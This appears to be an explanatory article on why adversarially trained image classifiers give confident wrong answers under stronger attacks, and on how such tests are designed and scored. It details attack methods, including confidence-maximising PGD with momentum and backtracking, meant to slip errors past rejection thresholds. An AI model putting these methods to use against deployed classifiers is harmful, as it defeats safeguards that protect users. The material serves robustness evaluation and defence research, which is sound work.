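# Why adversarially trained classifiers are confidently wrong under stronger attacks, and how this is tested

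## Adversarial training, confidence and what makes an attack stronger

Adversarial training makes a neural-network classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each input to push the network towards a mistake, and the network learns to give the altered input its original label. This helps a good deal against the kind of alteration used in training. Against a larger or better-chosen alteration, the classifier often still fails, and it tends to be highly confident in the wrong answer. This matters when a system uses confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person or a backup, because it won't pass on the confident errors. The problem is still unsolved. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared a wide range of current methods and found that several made classifiers harder to fool but made their uncertainty a worse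 guide to which answers were wrong.

Most of the research uses three collections of small images: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. Logits have no fixed scale, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

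$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.87. A network can therefore raise its confidence on every input without changing any of its answers.

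The largest probability a network outputs can be read as its confidence because of how the network is trained. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected value of this loss is lowest only when the outputs match the true probabilities of the classes given the input. A network that reached that minimum would be right 80% of the time when its confidence was 0.8. Real networks don't reach it. They measured a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and found that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by spreading the logits further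 apart.

Confidence is still useful. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses it as a score for picking out likely errors, but warns that it misleads "when viewed in isolation". The simplest rejection rule based on this score is to answer when confidence reaches a chosen threshold and decline otherwise.

### Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

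An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. If $x$ is an image with label $y$ and $f(x)$ is the predicted class, the attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ and $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the perturbation, and the budget $\varepsilon$ limits it. The norm and budget usually make up the threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goals and knowledge in the threat model, and recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

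The two most common norms are L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 0.03 gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.66. Shifting only one value by 0.8 gives 0.8 in both norms. So a small L∞ budget allows faint noise over the whole image, while an L2 budget also allows a strong change in a few places.

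Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attack changes every pixel by the full budget in that direction. This needs one gradient computation, but it assumes that the gradient at the starting point still gives the right directions all the way to the edge of the budget, which is often false.

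Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops that assumption. It takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, steps again, and whenever it leaves the allowed set it returns to the nearest point inside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the result to the allowed set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard attack. Its version starts at a random point inside the budget. On MNIST it took 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. More steps made the attack stronger in the paper's CIFAR-10 results. With the same budget throughout, an adversarially trained network classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step gradient-sign attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8%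 under twenty.

### What adversarial training optimises

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the loss low even on these worst-case images, which is the outer minimum. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then updates the network using the images PGD returns and their original labels.

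The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when the true class has probability 0.5, 0.01 when it has probability 0.99, and zero only at probability 1. A low loss at the worst point of the ε-ball, the region within distance $\varepsilon$ of the training image, therefore means high confidence in the true class everywhere in the ball. The objective has no term for points outside all the balls, so training doesn't directly constrain the network's output there. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, describe this as "no particular bias beyond the ε-ball" and observe that adversarial examples often lie just past its edge. Consistent with this, the accuracy of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues holds for every perturbation budget up to the 0.3 used in training and drops sharply soon after.

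Some failures outside the ball are unavoidable, though. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the digit. The best a classifier can do is report low confidence, but the objective above doesn't reward this.

### Three ways to exceed the training attack

Researchers say "stronger attack" of several different things, and the differences affect what a failure proves.

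The simplest way to strengthen an attack is to give it a larger budget in the same norm. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and then attacked them with 0.4. The error rate rose from 1.7% to 100%. Both figures exclude inputs rejected for low confidence, with the threshold set so that 99% of correctly classified clean images would pass, so the new errors were also confident. Every perturbation allowed at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.4, so the larger budget cannot make a good search less successful. Carlini and colleagues use this to check the attack itself. Its success should rise with the budget until the network's accuracy is no better than guessing, and if it does not, the search is probably at fault. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports an example with black-box attacks, which work without access to the target network's gradients. Much larger budgets did not make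 adversarially trained models collapse, and only one attack, TREMBA, became substantially more successful, at extremely large budgets.

An attacker can also search the same perturbation budget more effectively. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020) tested this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* using AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and one searches at random without gradients. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, but many later defences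 lost much more. Of 49 models, 13 lost more than ten percentage points and eight lost more than thirty; one went from 66.9% to 26.93%. The conjecture looks about right for the network that inspired it, but it doesn't justify testing other defences with PGD alone.

Part of the trouble lies in softmax. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

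When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero. Rounding can then make the whole gradient exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 defence appeared to have 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, but the full ensemble of attacks reduced this to 40.22%. Dividing that network's logits by a constant, which does not change its predictions, made ordinary PGD far more effective. Extreme confidence on correct answers can therefore make a network seem more robust than it is. Croce and Hein address this with a loss built from a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled.

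Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on gradient-sign examples with a large perturbation budget fitted those examples but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD) within the same budget. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who introduced the gradient-sign attack, later wrote that it was never meant as a strong test, and that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness.

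An L2 attack on an L∞-trained network is in general neither stronger nor weaker than the training attack. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) compares L∞ and L2 balls of equal volume, which for CIFAR-10 means budgets of about 0.03 and 0.8. A random point in the L∞ ball has 3,072 coordinates, each between −0.03 and 0.03 with a mean square of 0.0003, so its L2 length is about 0.96, which is more than 0.8. With so many coordinates, this length hardly varies from one point to the next. Almost all of the L∞ ball therefore lies outside the L2 ball, and the overlap is at most $10^{-578}$ of the volume.

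The volume argument is weaker than it seems because attackers do not choose points at random. Araujo and colleagues also ran real attacks. Against an ordinary network, L2 perturbations of length 0.83 had an average largest pixel change of 0.075. Against an L∞-trained network, perturbations of the same length had an average largest change of 0.200, so the attack had moved further from the region that training covered. L∞ training still gave some protection against L2 attacks. The L∞-trained network kept 43% accuracy under L∞ attack and 37% under L2 attack, while the ordinary network scored zero on both.

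Whether one threat model contains the other depends on the budgets. With those chosen in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), every L2 perturbation on MNIST fell inside the L∞ ball, so the L2 attack was the weaker of the two. On two other datasets, only 0.3% and 16% of L2 perturbations did. Defending against one norm can also require giving up robustness to the other. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for an artificial task with one strong feature and many faint ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists small L∞ changes but fails under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes and so lets an attacker use the whole budget on that feature. A classifier that sums the faint features is instead vulnerable to L∞ changes. For any classifier on this task, the average of the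 error rates under the two attacks is at least one half.

A network may also appear to resist attacks in a new norm because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only on L∞ perturbations, kept quite good accuracy under L2 attacks of size 4.5. A better L2 attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) fooled the network with a median perturbation of 1.15, while an established attack needed 3.24.

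Carlini and colleagues distinguish these cases by what the defender claimed. A better search within the stated budget can refute a claim of robustness. An attack that uses a larger budget or a new norm falls outside the claim, so it measures how far robustness generalises instead. This is worth measuring for any system whose attackers are not limited to the stated budget.

### Wrong, confidently wrong and badly calibrated

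A wrong answer is the basic failure, and robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that survive the attack, counts nothing else. A wrong answer with high confidence is worse, since it defeats rejection. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, measure it as overconfidence, the mean confidence over the errors:

$$o(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat{p} \;\big|\; \hat{y} \neq y\,\big]$$

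where $\hat{p}$ is the confidence and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. In everyday speech the word means being surer than one's record warrants. Here it refers to the errors alone. With ten classes it cannot fall below 0.1, because the largest of ten probabilities that sum to 1 is never smaller than that.

A classifier is calibrated if, across all its predictions, its confidence matches how often it is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, we can expect 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 to be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.

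Low calibration error does not guarantee low overconfidence, or the reverse. A classifier that gives confidence 0.9 to each of 100 images and gets 90 right has zero calibration error, but its overconfidence is 0.9, and no threshold can separate the ten errors from the rest. If an attack makes a classifier wrong on all 100 images, with confidence 0.2 each time, the calibration error is higher, at 0.2, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject every error. Grabinski and colleagues warn that calibration error is hard to interpret once accuracy drops below 50%, as it routinely does under strong attacks. The useful test for a system that relies on rejection is whether it gives errors lower confidence than correct answers.

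An early experiment with adversarial training already showed high confidence on the errors that remained. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with the gradient-sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Without adversarial training, a network of this kind misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on an equal mix of clean and gradient-sign examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. This average does not determine how many errors a given confidence threshold would catch, but because confidence cannot exceed 1, at least 62% of those errors must have had confidence above 0.5.

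The drop in average confidence from 97.6% to 81.4% is hard to interpret as an improvement, because the two averages cover different sets of errors. The test also used the same attack as training, so it shows that the classifier is still overconfident under an attack it was trained on, but not that it fails under a stronger one.

Researchers disagree about what causes that confidence and what to do about it. Some attribute it to the training labels, because adversarial training demands full confidence on perturbed images. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method of Stutz and colleagues, teaches the classifier to have low confidence on those images instead. Others attribute it to linear units and softmax outputs, which let confidence grow far from the data, and suggest radial basis networks, whose confidence fades with distance. A more direct approach is to train against stronger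 and more varied attacks, so that fewer attacks are unlike those seen in training. Sceptics of rejecting attacked inputs argue that recognising one is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly.

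## How a test of generalisation to stronger attacks is designed and scored

Researchers can test part of this disagreement by training a classifier against one attack, running other attacks on it, and counting the wrong answers it gives with high confidence. However, small choices in the experiment's design can make a weak defence look strong, and two common scores can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

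The researcher first fixes the training attack, then picks the held-out attacks, then sets the confidence threshold using only clean images. The researcher runs the attacks only after these steps, then scores the results. Stutz and colleagues followed this order when they compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT).

### Choosing the attacks

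Their training attack was 40 steps of PGD in the L∞ norm, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They then tested with attacks that training had not used:

| Held-out attack | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger L∞ budget | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| L2 budget | 3 | 2 |
| L1 budget (sum of all changes) | 18 | 24 |
| L0 budget (number of values changed) | 15 | 10 |
| Adversarial frame (attacker repaints the border) | 2 pixels wide | 3 pixels wide |

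Two further tests had no norm budget around a real image. One used ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. The other used distal adversarial examples, which the attacker makes by adjusting random noise until the classifier is confident about it. These images have no correct class, so any confident answer is a failure.

The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 changes both the norm and the size of the set of allowed perturbations. No training perturbation has an L2 length above about 1.66, so an L2 budget of 2 allows all of them and many more. A high error rate could therefore come from the new norm or from the larger set. To separate the two, a researcher would also need to test a smaller L2 budget, such as 0.8, at which the L2 and L∞ balls have about the same volume. On MNIST, the L2 ball does not contain the whole training ball, because a shift of 0.3 in all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 8.4 and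 the L2 budget is only 3.

Whether an attack is unseen also depends on the classifier. Multi-steepest descent, one of the rival methods in the comparison, trains on L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations together. Its MNIST network was trained on L2 perturbations up to 1.5, so the L2 test was new to that network only because the perturbations were larger. An ordinary adversarially trained network had not been trained on L2 perturbations at all.

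The networks should otherwise be alike, but some in this comparison were not. The CIFAR-10 network for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had about 46 million weights, against about 4 million for the CCAT network. Sournac and colleagues are stricter, holding the architecture, data augmentation, optimiser and length of training fixed, changing only the training objective, and repeating each run with three random seeds. Their benchmark is less informative about larger budgets, because its sweep of L∞ budgets stops at 8/255 (about 0.031), the same budget as its main evaluation. Its stronger attacks are mostly better searches, such as PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack.

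### Setting the threshold on clean images

Stutz and colleagues set aside 1,000 clean test images and choose a confidence threshold that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones pass. For CCAT on SVHN, the threshold was about 0.6. Applying the same 99% rule to every classifier makes their error rates comparable, since none can get a low error rate by rejecting many of the clean images it classifies correctly.

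A 1% allowance on fewer than 1,000 images covers at most ten, so the threshold depends on a handful of the least confident correct answers. When Stutz and colleagues relaxed the requirement to 98%, CCAT's error at the doubled L∞ budget fell from 53.1% to 44.1% on SVHN, but only from 92.4% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10. Results at two or three thresholds are therefore worth having, even though they describe the improvement as slight.

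The threshold and the rest of the rejection rule should be chosen without using attacked images, because a defender has to choose them before knowing which attack will come. Stutz and colleagues also tested two detectors that look for unusual activity inside the network, and they fitted the last stage of each detector separately to every threat model. They acknowledge that this gave the detectors an advantage over CCAT, whose threshold was the same throughout.

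A threshold can also be set by the share of wrong answers it accepts on clean data. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studies gates that decide whether to release a model's answer to a question about an image. Its main gate releases 10% of the wrong answers on clean images, and its threshold stays fixed under attack. This limits the errors users see in normal service but not how many correct answers the gate withholds, whereas the 99% rule does the reverse. The attack did harm at all three thresholds studied, including the loosest, which accepted 53% of the wrong answers on clean images.

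### Searching for a confident error

Ordinary PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is the same as minimising the probability of the true class. That is the wrong target when the classifier can reject. Suppose there are ten classes, the threshold is 0.6, and the attacker has two perturbations to choose from. The first leaves the true class with probability 0.01 and gives each of the other nine 0.11. The second leaves the true class with 0.20 and gives a single wrong class 0.80. The first has the higher loss, 4.6 against 1.6, so ordinary PGD prefers it, and the rejection rule catches it easily. The second would have got through. (With only two classes the problem disappears, because whatever the true class loses the other class gains.)

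An attack on a rejecting classifier should therefore maximise the largest probability among the wrong classes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\;\max_{k \neq y}\; p_k(x+\delta)$$

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2019) had proposed an attack with the same aim, MaxConfidence, in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*. It runs a separate attack towards each wrong class, nine of them on a ten-class problem, and keeps the result with the highest confidence. Stutz and colleagues instead recompute the inner maximum at every step of a single run. This takes less computation and lets the run change its target class on the way, but the run can also settle on whichever wrong class had the highest confidence near the start.

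The attacker usually does not need to know the threshold. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that when the threshold is at least one half, the best attack on a single image does not depend on its exact value. A wrong class with probability above one half must be the predicted class, so maximising that probability is always the right strategy. With a threshold below one half, this strategy can miss an error. If the threshold is 0.35, for example, an attacker who maximises wrong-class probability would prefer a perturbation that gives a wrong class 0.44 and the true class 0.46 to one that gives them 0.40 and 0.30, even though only the second causes an error.

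The objective alone is not enough, because CCAT makes it hard to optimise. Stutz and colleagues changed PGD in three ways. They added momentum, which means that each step follows a running average of past gradient signs, with nine tenths of the weight on the previous average:

$$g^{t} = 0.9\,g^{t-1} + 0.1\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta \max_{k\neq y} p_k(x+\delta^{t})\Big)$$

The second change was backtracking. The attack tries a step and brings the result back inside the budget and the valid pixel range. It keeps the step if the wrong-class confidence has risen; otherwise, it stays where it was and divides the step size by 1.1. The third change was to add a run from the unaltered image to the ten runs from random points. Each run lasts 1,000 iterations and returns the best perturbation it found.

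They measured what these changes do on SVHN, with the training budget of 0.03. The figures are error rates among accepted images, in per cent, for one run of the attack:

| Version of the attack | Starting point | Iterations | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No momentum or backtracking | clean image | 300 | 30.8 | 2.6 |
| Momentum | clean image | 300 | 38.1 | 2.6 |
| Momentum and backtracking | clean image | 200 | 46.2 | 5.0 |
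| Momentum and backtracking | clean image | 1,000 | 49.9 | 22.8 |
| Momentum and backtracking | clean image | 2,000 | 50.1 | 23.3 |
| Momentum and backtracking | random | 2,000 | 51.8 | 5.2 |

From the first row alone, a researcher would have concluded that CCAT was almost immune, since its error on clean SVHN images is already 2.1%. Running 200 iterations with backtracking takes about as much compute as 300 without, because backtracking needs an extra pass through the network in each iteration. With equal compute, backtracking raises CCAT's error from 2.6% to 5.0%. Most of the overall increase comes from running the attack with backtracking for longer, though the table has no long run without backtracking for comparison.

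Attacks that start from a random point work slightly better than those that start at the clean image against ordinary adversarial training, but far worse against CCAT. This is probably because CCAT's training flattens its output near the edge of the ball, so an attack that starts there has little slope to follow, while confidence still changes quickly near the clean image. Testing with random starts alone, the usual practice since the work of Mądry and colleagues, would have missed most of CCAT's confident errors.

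### Counting the errors that pass

Without rejection, the robust error is the share of test images for which some allowed version fools the classifier:

$$\mathrm{RErr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With $c(x)$ for the confidence and $\tau$ for the threshold, Stutz and colleagues define the thresholded robust error as

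$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\big]}{\sum_{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\big]}$$

The denominator counts the images with at least one allowed version confident enough to pass the threshold. The numerator counts the images with a passing version that the classifier gets wrong. If 90 of 100 test images have a passing version, and 27 of those have one that is misclassified, the thresholded robust error is 27/90, or 30%. The other ten images don't count because the classifier rejects every allowed version of them. If 60 of the 100 images had a misclassified allowed version at any confidence, the ordinary robust error would be 60%, and rejection would have halved it. When $\tau = 0$, every version passes and the two formulas give the same result.

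Nobody can check every allowed version of an image, so the researcher checks only the clean image and the best version the attack found. An image counts in the denominator if either version passes, and in the numerator if a version that passes is misclassified. Stutz and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on the true error if the attack is perfect, because the denominator can leave out images whose only passing versions are classified correctly. An imperfect attack lowers the reported error, usually by more than this omission raises it. If the attack in the example missed nine of the 27 vulnerable images, the reported error would be 20%.

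The formula also covers images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. If the wrong answer has low confidence, the rule rejects it, but an attacker can raise the confidence without changing the answer. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes an attack that ruins the uncertainty estimates without changing any prediction. Ordinary robust error would stay the same under this attack. Thresholded robust error would count the wrong answers that the attack lifts above the threshold, but not the correct answers that it pushes below. The measure does not penalise rejecting an image that has barely changed, although such rejections are a real drawback for users.

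### Taking the worst case for each image

When a classifier is tested against several attacks, its worst-case error rate is the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds. Papers often list an error rate for each attack and treat the highest as the worst case. Goodfellow shows that the highest rate can be far below the true worst case. Suppose there are two test images and two attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on a different image. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on each image succeeds every time. With $n$ images and $n$ attacks that each work on a different image, the highest single error rate is $1/n$ and the worst-case rate is still 100%.

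The remedy is to take the maximum over attacks for each image and then average over the images, which Goodfellow calls attack bundling. For a classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs, the evaluator keeps the most confident wrong answer for each image. The attack software must be set to search for these answers. A program that looks only for errors will stop working on an image once the classifier gets it wrong, but it should continue until the confidence in the wrong answer passes the rejection threshold.

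On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues bundled seven attacks with 84 starts in total and compared the result with the best single run:

| Thresholded robust error, L∞ budget 0.03 | Best single run | Second-best run | Worst case per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 13.7% | 39.1% |

Against ordinary adversarial training, one good attack run finds nearly all the errors. Against CCAT, different runs fool the classifier on different images, so combining them raises its error rate by 15.5 percentage points, to 39.1%. The combined rate for ordinary adversarial training is 56.0%. Combining runs therefore cuts CCAT's lead from 28.5 points to 16.9. Stutz and colleagues reasonably take the spread between runs as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack. But the spread also makes the 39.1% less trustworthy than the 56.0%, because further runs would probably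 fool CCAT on a few more images.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many perturbations and see the results before choosing one. Goodfellow discusses cases where this assumption fails, such as a service that bans accounts for suspicious queries, or an attacker who has too little time once the image is known. But an attacker with a private copy of the network can test perturbations on it and submit only the most effective one, so the worst case per image is the right result to report when a test assumes full knowledge of the defence.

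### Other scores and what they leave out

The thresholded robust error describes one threshold, and papers report several other scores beside it or in its place.

The false positive rate here is the share of attacked images that pass the threshold with a wrong answer, counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Excluding mistakes on clean images makes classifiers with poor clean accuracy look better. On CIFAR-10 at the training budget, the false positive rate was 47.6% for ordinary adversarial training and 59.9% for CCAT, a gap of more than 12 points. Their thresholded robust errors were 62.7% and 68.4%, less than six points apart, because the network with ordinary adversarial training made many more errors on clean images.

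The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, it averages over thresholds that no one would use. For example, suppose two classifiers each give 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. In the first, five wrong answers have higher confidence than every correct answer, and the other 95 have lower. In the second, five correct answers have lower confidence than every wrong answer, and the other 95 have higher. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. But a threshold that accepts 99% of the correct answers also accepts five wrong answers from the first classifier and all 100 from the second.

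AUROC and thresholded robust error can disagree on real networks too. A setting in CCAT controls how fast the target confidence falls as a perturbation grows. On SVHN, the slowest of the settings tested gave an AUROC of 0.74 and a thresholded robust error of 43.0%. A faster one gave a worse AUROC, 0.64, but a better error, 32.8%. Stutz and colleagues left AUROC out of their main results because of this disagreement.

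Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot prefer to show the whole trade-off with a success-failure curve. It plots the share of clean images the classifier accepts and gets right against the share of attacked images it accepts and gets wrong, as the threshold rises. A good classifier's curve stays close to the upper left, with many successes and few failures. Readers can find their own operating point on the curve, but two curves often cross, and then the plot does not show which classifier is better. Goodfellow adds that a paper defending a method should show only the curve for the bundled attack, because the curves for weaker attacks make the method look better than it is.

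Research on selective classification, where a classifier answers some inputs and declines others, uses two further measures, each the area under a curve. Both are computed by ranking inputs from most to least confident. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs it gets wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. AUGRC is the same average for generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of inputs. Lower values are better for both.

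Four inputs with one error among them are enough to show how the two areas differ:

| Position of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Least confident | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Most confident | 0.52 | 0.25 |

When an error moves up one place in the confidence ranking, AUGRC always rises by the same amount, but AURC rises more the closer the error is to the top. An error ranked first makes the selective risk 100% at the lowest coverage, so a few extremely confident errors can dominate AURC. This makes AURC suitable for an application that accepts only its most confident predictions, but misleading for one that accepts nearly all of them.

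Both areas mix the quality of the ranking with plain accuracy. For AUGRC the mixture has an exact form. Averaging over coverage amounts to placing the threshold at a random input, so AUGRC is the probability that one randomly chosen input is wrong and has higher confidence than another. With accuracy $a$ and AUROC $A$, and ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-a)\Big[a\,(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)\Big]$$

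The first term in the brackets covers an error outranking a correct answer, and the second covers one error outranking another, which happens half the time whatever the ranking. In the benchmark of Sournac and colleagues, an ordinary adversarially trained network with basic data augmentation had 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and an AUGRC of 0.123. Accuracy alone accounts for 0.117 of the AUGRC, which would remain even with a perfect ranking. The implied AUROC is about 0.97, higher than the 0.87 the same calculation gives for clean images.

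It would be odd if an attack made confidence a better guide, and the explanation is probably that AutoAttack searches for errors of any confidence. One of its four component attacks seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which leaves the image where two classes are almost tied and neither can have a probability much above one half. Under the confidence-maximising attack, Stutz and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.65 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at nearly the same budget. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the networks differ and because they compared each error with the clean version of the same image. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that AUGRC under AutoAttack understates how much an attacker could weaken a rejection rule.

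AURC must be interpreted with similar care. In the study of vision-language gates, the average AURC rose from 0.30 on clean images to 0.80 under attack. A ranking no better than chance has an AURC equal to the error rate, so an attack that made 80% of answers wrong could produce this result even if the confidence scores were uninformative rather than misleading. Accuracy has to be reported alongside AURC to distinguish the two cases.

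The two areas and AUROC do not measure how well a fixed threshold works. If an attack raised every input's confidence above a threshold chosen on clean data without changing the inputs' order, all three measures would stay the same, even though the classifier would now accept every input. The thresholded robust error is therefore more informative for a deployed system with a fixed rule. The areas are useful for comparing classifiers before the required coverage is known.

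### Checking that the attack works

These scores are reliable only if the attack finds the adversarial examples that exist, and attacks used in published evaluations have often missed them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that gave attacks no useful direction. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, all within the defences' stated threat models. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* explains that a list of failed attacks proves little because there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail without removing the adversarial examples.

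Carlini and colleagues list checks that can expose a broken search. Besides errors rising with the budget, they expect an attack with no effective limit to succeed on every image and an iterative attack to beat a single-step one. Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that do not, and both should beat random noise tried at least 10,000 times per image. These comparisons should hold for individual images as well as on average. They warn that a useless defence could pass every check, so passing does not prove robustness.

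The checks need adjusting when the classifier may reject, because a larger budget can then lower the thresholded robust error even if the attack is perfect. In the example with 27 wrong images out of 90, suppose a larger budget creates no new errors but gives three more images a version that passes the threshold and is classified correctly. The error then falls from 30% to 29% (27 out of 93). The number of images with a confident error can't fall as the budget grows, so the check should use that count.

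Rejection also changes the test with a very large budget. An ordinary classifier should end up guessing, while one that can reject inputs can legitimately keep its error low by refusing to answer. However, when pixels lie between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, including a clean image of another class that the classifier accepts, so the thresholded robust error must be 100%. If the reported curve levels off below that, the attacker's search has failed, and the evaluator can prove it with images already in the test set.

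Checking whether an attack has run for enough iterations can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that doubling the iterations does not find more errors. Against CCAT on SVHN, the attack without backtracking found 2.6% error after both 60 and 300 iterations, which suggested that the search had finished, but the improved attack found 22.8%. For a classifier that can reject inputs, tracking the wrong-class confidence on each image is a more sensitive check, because this confidence can rise for hundreds of iterations before any image crosses the threshold and the error rate changes.

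*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a more direct test. The test modifies the network slightly so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then runs the attack on the modified network. An attack that fails there is too weak to support any conclusion about the original network. The evaluations in 11 of 13 published defence papers failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it. For a classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs, the guaranteed adversarial example would also have to pass the confidence threshold. Otherwise, the test would only show that the attack can find errors the classifier already rejects.

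### How large a budget can be

All of this assumes that the altered image still belongs to its original class. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers restrict attackers to small changes for this reason, and advise them to justify the budgets they choose. A test of stronger attacks deliberately allows larger changes, which makes the assumption less safe.

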